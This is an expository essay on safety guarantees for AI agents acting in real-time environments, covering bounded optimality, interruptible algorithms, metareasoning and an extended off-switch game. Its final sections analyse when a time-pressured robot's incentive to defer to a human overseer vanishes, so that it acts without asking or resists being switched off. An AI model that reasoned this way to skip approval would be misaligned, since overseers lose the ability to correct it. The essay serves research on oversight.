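# Safety reasoning for agents that cannot pause the world to deliberate

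## When the environment changes while the agent thinks

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. Deliberation is any computing, thinking or consulting it does before acting, such as searching through possible futures, writing out a chain of reasoning or asking a person for permission. This takes time, but many arguments that an agent will be safe describe only what it does once deliberation has finished. That is enough for a program that proves theorems, because the problem doesn't change while it works. But the surroundings of a car, an aircraft, a trading program or a system that defends a computer network keep changing while the agent deliberates, so a decision that was right when it started may be wrong or useless by the time it acts.

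### Two agent loops

A synchronous environment stays still until the agent acts. The loop between the two runs like this:

1. The agent observes the current state.
2. It deliberates for as long as it needs.
3. It acts.
4. The environment moves to its next state, and the loop starts again.

A real-time environment keeps changing while the agent deliberates. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, write out the corresponding loop for agents built on language models:

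1. The agent observes the current state and starts to deliberate.
2. One update interval passes. Its length is fixed and does not depend on the agent.
3. If the agent has an action ready, the environment applies it. If not, the environment applies a default action.
4. The environment moves to its next state, whether or not the agent has finished.

If the update interval is longer than the agent ever needs to think, the real-time loop is equivalent to the synchronous one. Shortening the interval increases the time pressure.

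The default action is whatever happens when no chosen action is ready in time. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) had to pick a default for each of the three test games they built in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. The player keeps moving in the same direction in two of the games and stands idle in the third, a cooking game. Every environment that cannot pause needs a default. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) explain in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* that the description of such an environment is incomplete until it covers the moments when the agent has selected no action.

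The synchronous loop is partly a habit from simulation. *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (2018) describes how a simulated world advances during only one step of the program, so no time passes between observing and acting. On a physical robot, time passes during every computation, so the robot always acts on delayed information. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) divides this delay into the time to observe a state, the time to compute an action and the time to apply it. All three can vary unpredictably, and long delays tend to follow long delays because a congested network or overloaded processor usually stays that way for a while.

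### Stale states

A stale state is a state of the world that the agent is still reasoning about after the world has changed. In the game Snake, the snake never stops and must not hit a wall. Suppose it has three free squares ahead. The agent correctly plans to move two squares forward and then turn left. Planning takes two updates, and at each one the default action moves the snake one square forward. Only one free square remains when the agent starts to follow the plan, so the second move drives the snake into the wall. Wen and colleagues recorded this kind of crash by an agent that had no information that the snake had moved while the agent was reasoning.

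An agent can account for its own delay by planning for the state in which its action will take effect. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *Finding the Time to Think*. A fast reflex policy plays the game while a slower search runs, and the search starts by simulating the moves that the reflex policy will make in the meantime.

This helps only as far as the agent can predict the world. Riemer and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the loss per decision from acting on old information is at least proportional to 1 − pⁿ, where n is the number of updates that pass during deliberation and p is the probability of the most likely next state in the environment's least predictable situation. If everything is deterministic, p is 1 and the loss vanishes, however slow the agent is. With p at 0.9 and ten updates, 1 − pⁿ is about 0.65.

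### Three kinds of time pressure

How much an agent loses by acting late depends on how the action's value changes with time. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), a paper about finding the best program a given machine can run, Russell and Subramanian call a task environment real-time if an action's utility depends on when the agent executes it. They define three cases.

- With a fixed deadline, the agent knows the moment in advance. An action is worth the same at any time up to the deadline, and afterwards it has no effect on the outcome. Using all the available time costs nothing.
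- With a steady cost of time, every unit of delay subtracts the same amount c, so that acting at time t₂ instead of t₁ costs c(t₂ − t₁). Keeping a taxi waiting is their example. It can only be an approximation, because nobody can go on losing at a constant rate forever.
- With a deadline at an uncertain moment, the agent has only a probability distribution over when it will fall. Sometimes a warning signal, which they call a herald, announces it, and an agent with an answer in hand can still act. Without a herald the agent is "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff", like a researcher who keeps polishing a paper while a rival may be about to publish.

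The running example is a machine that sorts mail. Letters arrive at random intervals, and the machine must send each one to a bin or reject it before the next arrives. If the machine is late, it jams.

The kind of time pressure affects which decision procedure is best, even on the same hardware. Russell and Subramanian give an agent three procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, that take two, five and seven seconds. If the deadline is fixed at ten seconds, the seven-second procedure is the obvious choice. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any point in those ten seconds, and a signal announces it, the seven-second procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, which gives an expected quality of 0.21. The five-second procedure finishes in time half the time and has an expected quality of 0.25.

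They also distinguish computable from feasible behaviour. Behaviour is computable if some program eventually produces the right output, and feasible if a program on the given machine produces it at the right time. Far fewer behaviours are feasible than computable. A proof that an agent's procedure ends in the safe choice may therefore establish only that the safe behaviour is computable.

### Why doing nothing is a choice

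An undecided agent still affects what happens next, because a default action takes effect. Schneider and colleagues therefore sort failures in their games into two groups. In a failure by action, the agent reasons badly and moves into the path of a car. In a failure by inaction, the agent is still reasoning in its lane, perhaps well, when a car hits it. Failures by inaction can happen only in a real-time environment. At the highest speed they tested, an agent trained in the synchronous version of the game lost every round this way.

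Stopping does not always keep an agent safe, as a simple case in Fraichard's *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (2007) shows. A robot moves along a line at speed v and can brake or accelerate at a rate of at most a. To avoid a stationary object ahead, it needs a distance of v²/2a, which is 10 metres if it travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the object is instead moving towards the robot at speed u, it will hit the robot even after the robot has stopped. The robot has to stop and then reverse until it is moving away as fast as the object approaches, which requires a distance of (v + u)²/2a. If the object also travels at 10 metres per second, that distance is 40 metres, so a robot that treats standing still as safe and waits until the object is 10 metres away will react far too late.

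Loss from inaction also accumulates while an agent thinks. Riemer and colleagues split an agent's total loss in a real-time environment into parts due to learning, inaction and delay. In the worst case, where the default action is always a poor choice, an agent that thinks, acts and only then thinks again has an inaction loss per second proportional to 1/e − 1/d, where e is the time between environment updates and d is the time the agent takes to decide. If the environment updates every tenth of a second and a decision takes one second, the agent takes the default action at nine updates out of ten. More experience does not reduce this loss. Running several copies of the agent with staggered starting times can, because one of them then has an action ready at each update. Each action is still based on the state from a second ago, so the loss from delay remains.

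### The agent's speed, the overseer's and the environment's

Comparing the agent only with its environment leaves out the overseer, the person or system entitled to approve, correct or stop the agent. In the Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake experiments of Muppidi and colleagues, the game advances about nine times a second. The reflex policy needs roughly two milliseconds, a small fraction of one frame, and the longest search lasts four frames. If a person had to approve each move and took two seconds to do it, about eighteen frames would pass, so the overseer would be too slow for the game even though the agent has ample time to think.

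An agent can be slower than the human it works with, as when a large language model meant to assist a driver takes half a minute to reason about an obstacle. An argument about safety under time pressure therefore has to specify who is short of time, because a faster computer for the agent doesn't give the overseer more time.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, raised the problem when learning machines had just begun to beat their own programmers at checkers. Wiener argued that even if people can understand everything a machine does, they may not do so until long after it has finished its task, when their criticism comes too late to matter. An overseer with the power to intervene also needs to know when to use it, and Wiener warned that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In one example, which involves no fast machinery in the ordinary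 sense, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises production, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. An overseer's response time therefore includes the time to notice a problem, understand it and decide what to do, as well as the time to press a switch.

### What a guarantee promises

A guarantee is a statement about behaviour that has been proved under stated assumptions. In *Motion Safety with People*, Fraichard (2015) explains that a designer can prove a robot will never collide with anything, provided that the robot always decides in time and has a complete model of the future over a long enough period. No such model exists for a space with people in it. A cautious robot might allow for every place a person could go, but that region grows with time until it covers the whole room, and then no plan counts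 as safe. Fraichard advises "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing", and proposes guaranteeing only that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. If everything else that moves follows the same rule, there are no collisions.

Guarantees can also be weaker in other ways. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects the versions used for agents that learn by trial and reward. The strictest requires the safety cost to stay at or below a set limit at every step, with probability one. A guarantee with a stated probability limits the chance that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in an episode, for example to one in a hundred. A guarantee on average limits the expected total of safety costs over an episode.

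A limit on average harm can allow much greater harm in individual episodes. An agent limited to an average of one unsafe step per episode can comply by taking one in every episode, or by taking a hundred in one episode out of a hundred and none in the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) works through a small case in which an agent can either leave or repeatedly take an action that brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage. Under an *always* limit of five units, which applies to every episode, the best policy takes the action five times and leaves. Under an average limit of five, the best policy takes the action with probability 5/6 at each step and otherwise leaves. About a third of episodes then exceed five units, and roughly one in forty reaches twenty.

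The probability of entering an unsafe state can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting the average to 0.01 unsafe steps also keeps that probability at or below 0.01. The reverse does not hold, and Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress that the two limits are not equivalent in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where they train humanoid robots and drones under such limits. A stated probability also needs a stated duration. Their bound on safety violations during training holds with probability at least 1 − Kδ over K policy updates, so a δ of 0.001 gives at least 99.9% for one update and at least 90% for a hundred.

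A guarantee that holds only *in the limit* of long experience is weaker still. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines an agent as strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of some class, its behaviour eventually becomes optimal, and as weakly so if that holds on average over time. Neither definition restricts what happens before then. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives the example of an agent that destroys itself on its first step. It receives zero reward from then on whatever it does, so all its later actions are equally good and it counts as asymptotically optimal. Less contrived agents have a similar problem. To be sure of becoming optimal, an agent has to keep trying everything, and *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated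 unless the environment offers lasting near-perfect reward.

The stronger forms of safety guarantee are also harder to prove when the environment changes while the agent thinks. They require safety "at every step", which normally means at every decision the agent makes. If the environment updates ten times during one deliberation, a proof about decisions covers one state in ten, and someone has to prove separately that the default action is safe in the other nine.

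### Where safety arguments assume free time

Arguments about safe agents assume at four points that delay has no consequences. Three of these assumptions appear in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models a robot that can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides.

- The agent's planning: standard models of learning agents let any amount of computation take place between one state and the next, at no cost.
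- Waiting for approval: in the off-switch game, an action has the same value to the human whether the robot takes it at once or after she has considered it.
- The overseer's judgement: the game's main theorem needs a human who blocks exactly the harmful actions, and even the error-prone human whom Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider later makes no more mistakes when she is hurried.
- The harmlessness of stopping: switching the robot off has a fixed value of zero in the game, whatever the robot was in the middle of doing, and Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), likewise describe a "big red button" that leads the agent "into a safer situation".

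## What the theory of time-limited reasoning proves

In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers began to drop the assumption that planning takes no time and to consider how an agent's computing time affects its success. Their theorems are mostly about which program is best for a given machine, and how good a program's answer is guaranteed to be if it may have to stop at any moment.

### Four notions of rationality

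Russell and Subramanian compare four standards that a designer might set for an agent.

- Perfect rationality: the agent acts at every instant so as to maximise its expected utility, given what it has observed. Choosing an action takes time, so no real agent can do this except in trivial environments.
- Calculative rationality: the agent eventually returns the action that was right when it began to deliberate. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end meets this standard, although it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
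- Metalevel rationality: for each decision, the agent carries out the best possible combination of computations and action, with the cost of computing taken into account. The statistician I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality in 1971. Picking the right computations is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem.
- Bounded optimality: the agent runs the best program that its machine can run in its environment.

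Only bounded optimality is always attainable. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, each with some expected score, so at least one has the highest. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory that plays under a tournament clock. No program on it can play perfectly, because a search to the end of the game would lose on time. But at least one program that fits in its memory must have the best expected result.

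Nobody knows which program that is, since the definition guarantees only that it exists. The best program also doesn't have to be safe. If the machine is far too slow for its environment, even the best program it can run may fail most of the time.

### The formal definition

An agent function f gives an action for every history of observations, at every time step. "Nothing yet" counts as an action. A program l that runs on a machine M produces one such function, written Agent(l, M), and the feasible functions are the ones that some program on that machine produces:

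Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that runs on M }

Unlike computability, feasibility therefore depends on the machine M. Perfect rationality is defined without reference to M, so the perfectly rational function often lies outside Feasible(M).

Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of running l on M in a set of environments E. A bounded-optimal program is then

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all programs l that run on M.

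The formula needs no separate penalty for thinking. While the program computes, the environment moves on, and V already includes the consequences.

### Choosing procedures for an uncertain deadline

Russell and Subramanian prove their optimality theorems for a simple agent that runs one or more decision procedures in sequence, each with a fixed running time and an expected quality. At the deadline, the agent acts on the best recommendation it has produced. If the deadline is known, the best program is the single procedure of highest quality that finishes in time. If utility instead falls by c every second, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality minus c times its running time. If the deadline is uncertain but a signal marks its arrival, a sequence can be better than any single procedure, because the agent has a rough answer early and a better one later.

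A performance profile shows how the quality of a program's answer depends on when the program stops. When an agent runs a sequence of procedures, the profile is a staircase that never goes down, because the agent keeps its best completed answer. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in some period, the expected quality is proportional to the area under the staircase over that period.

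In the earlier example, the three procedures had qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and took two, five and seven seconds, and the deadline was equally likely to fall at any point within ten seconds. An agent that runs the first procedure and then the second has no answer for two seconds, an answer of quality 0.2 for the next five, and an answer of quality 0.5 for the last three. Its expected quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as for the second procedure alone. No program can do better for this example.

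The comparison below is not in Russell and Subramanian's paper. It extends the example by adding the chance that the deadline arrives before the agent has any answer.

| Program | When answers are ready | Expected quality | Chance of no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second procedure alone | 5 s | 0.25 | 50% |
| First, then second | 2 s and 7 s | 0.25 | 20% |
| Third procedure alone | 7 s | 0.21 | 70% |
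| First, then third | 2 s and 9 s | 0.21 | 20% |

The first two programs score equally by the theory's measure, but one of them has no answer ready two and a half times as often as the other. The scores are equal because a missing answer counts as zero. If a missing answer instead lowers the score by h, because a harmful default action takes effect, the scores become 0.25 − 0.5h for the second procedure alone and 0.25 − 0.2h for the sequence. When h is 1, these scores are −0.25 and 0.05. A designer who wants the safer program therefore has to include the harm in the utility function or separately limit the chance of a missing answer.

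In their mail-sorting example, Russell and Subramanian ensure that the machine always has an answer. They add a procedure that rejects a letter in zero time, and since a signal announces each new letter, the machine never jams. This works because a rejected letter can lie harmlessly in a bin, whereas a moving car has no safe action it can complete instantly.

They also simulated the sorter with forty networks of different speeds, assuming that accuracy rises steeply at first and then levels off. At the best setting, six letters a minute, the optimal sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable. They conclude that an agent with limited computing power should probably have several default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated.

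These results require the designer to know each procedure's quality and running time and the distribution of deadlines. Russell and Subramanian relax only the requirement about quality, so their result does not cover an agent that is wrong about how much time it has. If the agent learns procedures that are within ε of the best and estimates their quality to within ε′, the program it assembles loses at most ε + 2ε′ compared with the optimum. For example, if ε and ε′ are both 0.01, there are five procedures, and each procedure and each estimate has a 0.1% chance of missing its error limit, the loss is at most 0.03 with a probability of at least 99%.

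### Making a contract algorithm interruptible

An interruptible (or anytime) algorithm can stop at any moment and return its best answer so far. A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance and may return nothing useful if it stops earlier. Real-time environments need interruptible algorithms, but contract algorithms are typically much easier to design and maintain (Angelopoulos and López-Ortiz, 2018, *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving*). In 1991, Russell and Zilberstein found a general way to convert a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. Their method runs the contract algorithm repeatedly, doubling its time on each run, and keeps the answer from the last completed run.

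Suppose the runs take one, two, four and eight seconds, so they finish after one, three, seven and fifteen seconds. If the interruption comes after 6.9 seconds, the four-second run is unfinished and the agent has only the answer from the two-second run. If the agent had known the deadline, it could have used all 6.9 seconds for a single run, 3.45 times as long.

The worst case for any number of runs follows in the same way:

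1. The run of length 2ᵏ finishes at time 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1.
2. The worst moment for an interruption is just before that, when the longest completed run has length 2ᵏ⁻¹.
3. The ratio of elapsed time to useful time is then (2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/2ᵏ⁻¹ = 4 − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, which approaches 4 but never reaches it.

The agent therefore always has an answer at least as good as the one the contract algorithm would give in a quarter of the elapsed time. A processor four times as fast would make up for not knowing the deadline, which is why the ratio is called the acceleration ratio.

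The worst-case ratio is lowest when each run is twice as long as the one before. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020) gives the ratio as a²/(a − 1), where *a* is the growth factor from one run to the next. The ratio is 4 for a factor of 2, and 4.5 for a factor of either 1.5 or 3.

Zilberstein and colleagues proved that no schedule of any kind has a ratio below 4. A short argument shows why:

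1. Suppose that some schedule achieves a ratio r below 4, and let Sᵢ be the total length of its first i runs.
2. Just before run i + 1 finishes, the longest completed run has length Sᵢ − Sᵢ₋₁, so Sᵢ₊₁ can be at most r(Sᵢ − Sᵢ₋₁).
3. Let g be the factor by which the total grew at the last run, Sᵢ/Sᵢ₋₁. Dividing by Sᵢ shows that the next growth factor is at most r − r/g.
4. Since g + r/g is never less than 2√r, the next growth factor is at most g − (2√r − r).
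5. For any r below 4, 2√r − r is positive. The growth factor therefore falls by at least that amount at every run and must eventually drop below 1. But the total time cannot shrink, so no such schedule exists.

Doubling schedules are essentially the only ones that reach 4, as *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) reports.

The guarantee begins only when the first run is complete, so an earlier interruption leaves the agent with no result. The guarantee is also about running time, and what it implies about the quality of the result can be much weaker. If a route planner needs three seconds to find any route, an agent interrupted after 6.9 seconds has no route, because its longest completed run took two seconds.

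The factor also changes when the agent has several problems to work on and doesn't know which answer it will need. For n problems on m processors, the best possible factor is (n/m)((m + n)/n)^((m + n)/m). This is 6.75 for one processor working on two problems and about 2.6 for two processors working on one. Angelopoulos and López-Ortiz credit the formula to Bernstein and colleagues, and the proof that it is optimal to López-Ortiz and colleagues.

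### Predicting the interruption

A system often has some idea of when it will have to stop. A medical program may expect a question shortly before a scheduled operation, for example. Angelopoulos and Kamali showed how to use such a prediction without giving up the worst-case factor of 4. The system scales its doubling schedule so that one run ends exactly at the predicted moment. If the prediction is ten seconds, the last run takes five seconds and the shorter runs before it take the other five. If the prediction is right, the factor is 2, and no schedule that keeps the worst-case factor of 4 can do better. A designer who accepts a worst-case factor of 4.5 can get 1.5 when the prediction is right.

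This schedule is fragile. If the interruption comes at 9.99 seconds, the five-second run is lost and the ratio returns to almost 4. Angelopoulos and Kamali add a buffer so that the run ends a little before the predicted moment. A 10% buffer raises the ratio for a correct prediction from 2 to about 2.2, but the agent has its long answer ready even if the interruption comes up to 10% early. For a safety system, the buffer is probably well worth the higher ratio, because hazards often arrive slightly sooner than expected.

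In *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) studied predictions given as a probability distribution. With the worst-case factor still at 4, a schedule can always reduce the ratio of the expected interruption time to the expected length of the longest completed run to about 2.77 (4 ln 2), and they proved that for some distributions no schedule can do better. For the least favourable distribution, the loss grows smoothly as the prediction gets worse, without the sudden jump that a single predicted moment causes. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (2025) adds an efficient way to recompute the schedule when a later predicted time replaces an earlier one between runs.

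### One program for every deadline

Russell and Subramanian apply the doubling idea to whole agent programs. They run the best program for a known deadline of one time unit, then the best for two units, four, eight and so on. The result is a universal program, which needs no information about the distribution of deadlines. On a machine about four times as fast, it does at least as well as a program designed for the particular deadline does on the original machine.

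With the three procedures above and a unit of one second, the universal program consists of an empty step, the first procedure twice and then the third. On the faster machine, it has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The optimal program on the original machine has an answer of quality 0.2 after two seconds and one of quality 0.5 after seven seconds. The universal program's answer is at least as good at every moment, so it scores at least as well whatever the deadline.

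The general theorem is looser. It applies only to environments above some level of complexity, and if the component programs are optimal only up to some speed factor, the machine must be faster by four times that factor. The universal program also needs a way to determine when to stop, and a signal announcing the deadline is enough. If there is no deadline but the loss from delay is known, the designer can supply a target quality at which the program stops and acts. Russell and Subramanian do not cover deadlines that arrive without a signal, which many accidents resemble.

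An engineer who already has the fastest available computer can't make up the factor of 4 with faster hardware. The theorem still guarantees performance at least as good as that of the best specially designed program on a computer a quarter as fast.

### When more thinking is worth its cost

An interruptible algorithm can stop at any moment, but something still has to decide when it should. Metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning, treats this as a decision like any other. Russell and Wefald defined the value of a computation in 1991, and *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies their idea to language models. If b stands for the agent's present beliefs and b′ for its beliefs after a computation c, the value is

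VOC(c, b) = E[ max E(U(a) | b′) ] − max E(U(a) | b) − cost(c),

where each maximum is over the available actions a. In words, it is the expected improvement in the chosen action, minus the cost of the computation. The agent carries out the most valuable computation first and acts when none has a positive value.

Suppose that one action is worth 0.6 for certain and another is worth either 1 or 0, with equal probability. Acting now yields 0.6. A computation that reveals the value of the second action raises the expected result to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If each second of delay reduces the result by 0.05, a two-second computation is worth doing and a five-second one isn't. A computation that could not change the agent's choice has no value, however much the agent would learn from it.

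*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) works through an intensive care case in which a program must decide whether to start a costly treatment while the patient is short of breath. More computing makes the program's estimate more precise, but the estimate loses value as the patient waits, at a rate a physician specified in advance. Its net value therefore rises to a peak and then falls, and the program should stop computing at the peak.

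Greater urgency can also change which method is best. Horvitz uses curves, but some illustrative numbers show the effect. Suppose that a slow method gives an answer worth 0.9 after a minute, a fast one gives 0.6 after ten seconds, and a stored rule gives 0.4 at once. If an answer loses 0.5% of its original value per second, the slow method is best, at 0.63. At 1% per second, the fast method is best, at 0.54. At 5% per second, the stored rule is best, since the fast answer has fallen to 0.3. Horvitz likewise concludes that under severe time pressure, a default policy prepared beforehand may be worth more than anything the system can compute.

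The value of a computation is hard to calculate because one computation may be useful only in combination with others. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes an agent that must predict which of two outcomes will occur. It scores 1 if it is right and -1 if it is wrong, minus a penalty for every computation. Suppose each computation simulates the outcome once and the agent starts with no preference. After one simulation, its expected score before penalties is 1/3. A second simulation leaves this unchanged, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would stop. But if the second simulation contradicts the first, a third can break the tie, and the option of running it raises the expected score to 0.4. If the penalty is small enough, the agent would therefore do better to continue after the first simulation.

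Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that ideal metareasoning is often intractable. In one of their examples, a newspaper company has five hours to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much it would save by spending any given time on each city. Its best plan is to spend three hours on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city, which saves 4. Because one extra hour can change the whole plan, the agent cannot build up the best allocation hour by hour. The general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. It becomes easy if each additional hour always improves the result less than the one before, but many algorithms don't meet this condition because they have a setup phase that improves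 nothing.

Choosing which tests to run to identify the state of the world is harder still in general (PSPACE-hard). These are worst-case results, and Conitzer and Sandholm do not offer them as an argument against metareasoning. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) makes the practical point that some metareasoning can be better than none, but perfect metareasoning is likely to take more computation than its benefits justify.

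### The regress of deciding how long to decide

If an agent should think about how long to think, it seemingly should also think about how long to spend on that. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, uses the example of a person deciding how much to save for retirement. The first problem is to choose an amount. The next is to choose a way of working out the amount, then a way of choosing among those ways, and there is no obvious place to stop. People do stop after a few steps, and Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, asks what makes it rational to do so.

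Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives a mathematical reply. An agent might have to choose between $100 and a payment of $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent knows this rule but not whether the number is prime, and can guess, calculate, or look for a better way to calculate. Lipman adds these options to the original choice, then adds the ways of choosing among them, and continues through infinitely many levels and beyond. He proves that this process reaches a fixed point, where every way of refining the decision is already among the options. The agent then takes whichever option it perceives as best.

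The agent does not have to work through these levels, because whoever builds the model does the construction. So the regress does not make the idea of an optimal decision procedure incoherent. But Lipman allows the agent's perceptions to be wildly wrong, and the theorem sets no limit on how long the perceived best option takes.

Thorstad objects that an infinite hierarchy of problems has little to do with the problems a limited agent faces, since each level takes much more effort than the last and soon adds almost nothing. Another reply to the regress is to look for an action that the agent would reach from every sufficiently high level. Thorstad reports that Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, found that such a solution exists only if the agent would choose the same action whatever the state of the world, and such an agent ignores its evidence.

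Engineers usually cut the regress short. Horvitz notes that a designer has to limit metalevel effort, from experience or by rule of thumb. Bounded optimality is a more principled version of this approach, because the designer chooses the whole program before it runs. V already includes any time the program later spends reasoning about its own reasoning. The weakness is that the designer must have anticipated the environment. Russell and Subramanian expect that a learning agent whose program is too small would have to keep rewriting that program as it became obsolete.

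Even an excellent policy for how long to think will sometimes produce a bad action. Thorstad illustrates this with a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs ten cents, although the right answer is five. A person could avoid all such mistakes only by checking every quick answer, which would take too much time, so a sensible policy allows some mistakes. Thorstad concludes that a rational policy does not make each resulting answer rational. Similarly, a proof that an agent divides its thinking time well doesn't show that any particular action is safe.

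### What the theorems leave out

The theorems bound how much answer quality an agent loses, on average or in the worst case, when it has less time. Russell and Subramanian assume that quality is never negative, so in their model any completed answer is at least as good as none. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot for which a wrong answer is worse than none. It stands in front of a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It gains 2 if it climbs down a staircase, 1 if it jumps over a hole, and nothing if it walks away. If it tries to climb down or jump over the wrong kind of gap, it is destroyed.

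Suppose the robot drops a small object and hears it land. The sound rules out a canyon and makes a staircase twice as likely as a hole. If the deadline arrives now and the robot acts on its most probable answer, it will be destroyed one time in three. Walking away was safe from the start, so the half-finished investigation is useful only if the robot knows not to act on it.

In Russell and Subramanian's model, every procedure also works from the observation the agent made at the start, and the quality of an action doesn't decline while the agent computes, as long as it meets the deadline. After each action, the environment resets to a fresh random state, so a disaster affects only that episode's score. This is nearly true for a mail sorter, but a vehicle that has crashed can't start again from a fresh state.

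An interruptible algorithm also doesn't guarantee that the agent can safely interrupt its *actions*. A driver who begins to overtake with only the first half of a plan may be in the oncoming lane when the thinking time runs out, and would have been safer with no plan. A planner avoids this only if every partial plan it returns includes a proved way to reach safety. Some planners in control engineering meet this condition.

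## Proofs that an agent will defer to humans, with waiting time added

An agent that can't tell whether an action is safe may be able to defer to an overseer who can, which means waiting for the overseer's decision before acting. Several theorems give conditions under which an agent will defer, or at least will not resist being switched off. Most of them are about incentives and compare what the agent can expect from deferring with what it can expect from going ahead. Nearly all of them assume that the world doesn't change while the human decides.

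### The incentive to defer in the off-switch game

In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot tries to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It is considering an action worth U to her, which may be negative. She knows U and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's three options have these values:

- Acting at once is worth E[U], the average value under the robot's belief.
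- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Proposing the action and waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)] if the human is rational, because she allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative.

The incentive to defer is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ is never negative, and it is strictly positive if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative. In that case the robot does best to leave the off switch alone, even when it is almost sure that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a standard theorem of decision theory, that a rational decision-maker can't expect to lose by receiving information, provided the information is free.

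Suppose the robot believes U is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so the action has a 16% chance of being harmful. Acting at once is worth 1, and waiting is worth 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083, so the incentive to defer is about 0.083. The incentive is small because the human's answer changes the outcome only in the 16% of cases where she says no, and in most of those the harm is slight.

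### Charging for the wait

The calculations under this heading are not in the paper. They keep its rational human and add a price for her thinking time.

If waiting has a fixed cost c, the robot should defer only when c is below Δ, which is 0.083 in the example. If the action instead loses value during the wait, so that an approved action is worth only a fraction 1 − d of what it was, deferring pays when (1 − d) × 1.083 is more than 1. The limit for d is about 7.7%. The limit depends heavily on how uncertain the robot is:

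| Standard deviation of the robot's belief (mean 1) | Chance that the action is harmful | Incentive to defer | Largest loss of value that still leaves deferring best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 28% |

If the action loses 1% of its original value per second, the most uncertain of these robots should wait up to 28 seconds for an answer and the most confident less than half a second. A robot that goes ahead without asking meets the standards of the game, since by its own estimate the human is better off, but that estimate may be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues already warn that an agent with too much confidence in its estimates will be hard to correct. Losing value while waiting makes the problem worse, because a little overconfidence is then enough to remove the incentive to defer.

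A loss of value during the wait reverses the result only when the robot would otherwise act. If the robot expects the action to do harm, it would otherwise switch off, which is worth 0, and even a much reduced chance of a useful action is worth more. A fixed penalty for waiting can reverse the result in both cases.

The answer may also come too late. Suppose it arrives in time with probability p, and otherwise a default action takes effect and does harm h. Deferring is then worth 1.083p − (1 − p)h. If the default is harmless (h = 0), the answer must arrive in time in at least 92% of cases for deferring to beat acting at once. This threshold rises to 96% if h is 1 and to more than 99% if h is 10.

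### When switching off does harm

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of switching off to zero "without loss of generality". For a single decision at a single moment, this is only a choice of scale. Once time passes, it is a real assumption, because stopping now and stopping after the wait can have different values. The following calculations, which are also not in the paper, suppose that stopping at once is worth 0, stopping after the wait does harm k, and the wait itself does no harm.

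If the human doesn't know about this harm, she still switches the robot off whenever U is negative. With the same normal belief, deferring is worth 1.083 − 0.159k, which falls below 1, the value of acting, once k is more than about 0.53. If she takes the harm into account, she vetoes only actions worse than −k. Deferring is then never worse than acting, but with k equal to 1, the incentive to defer drops from 0.083 to 0.008.

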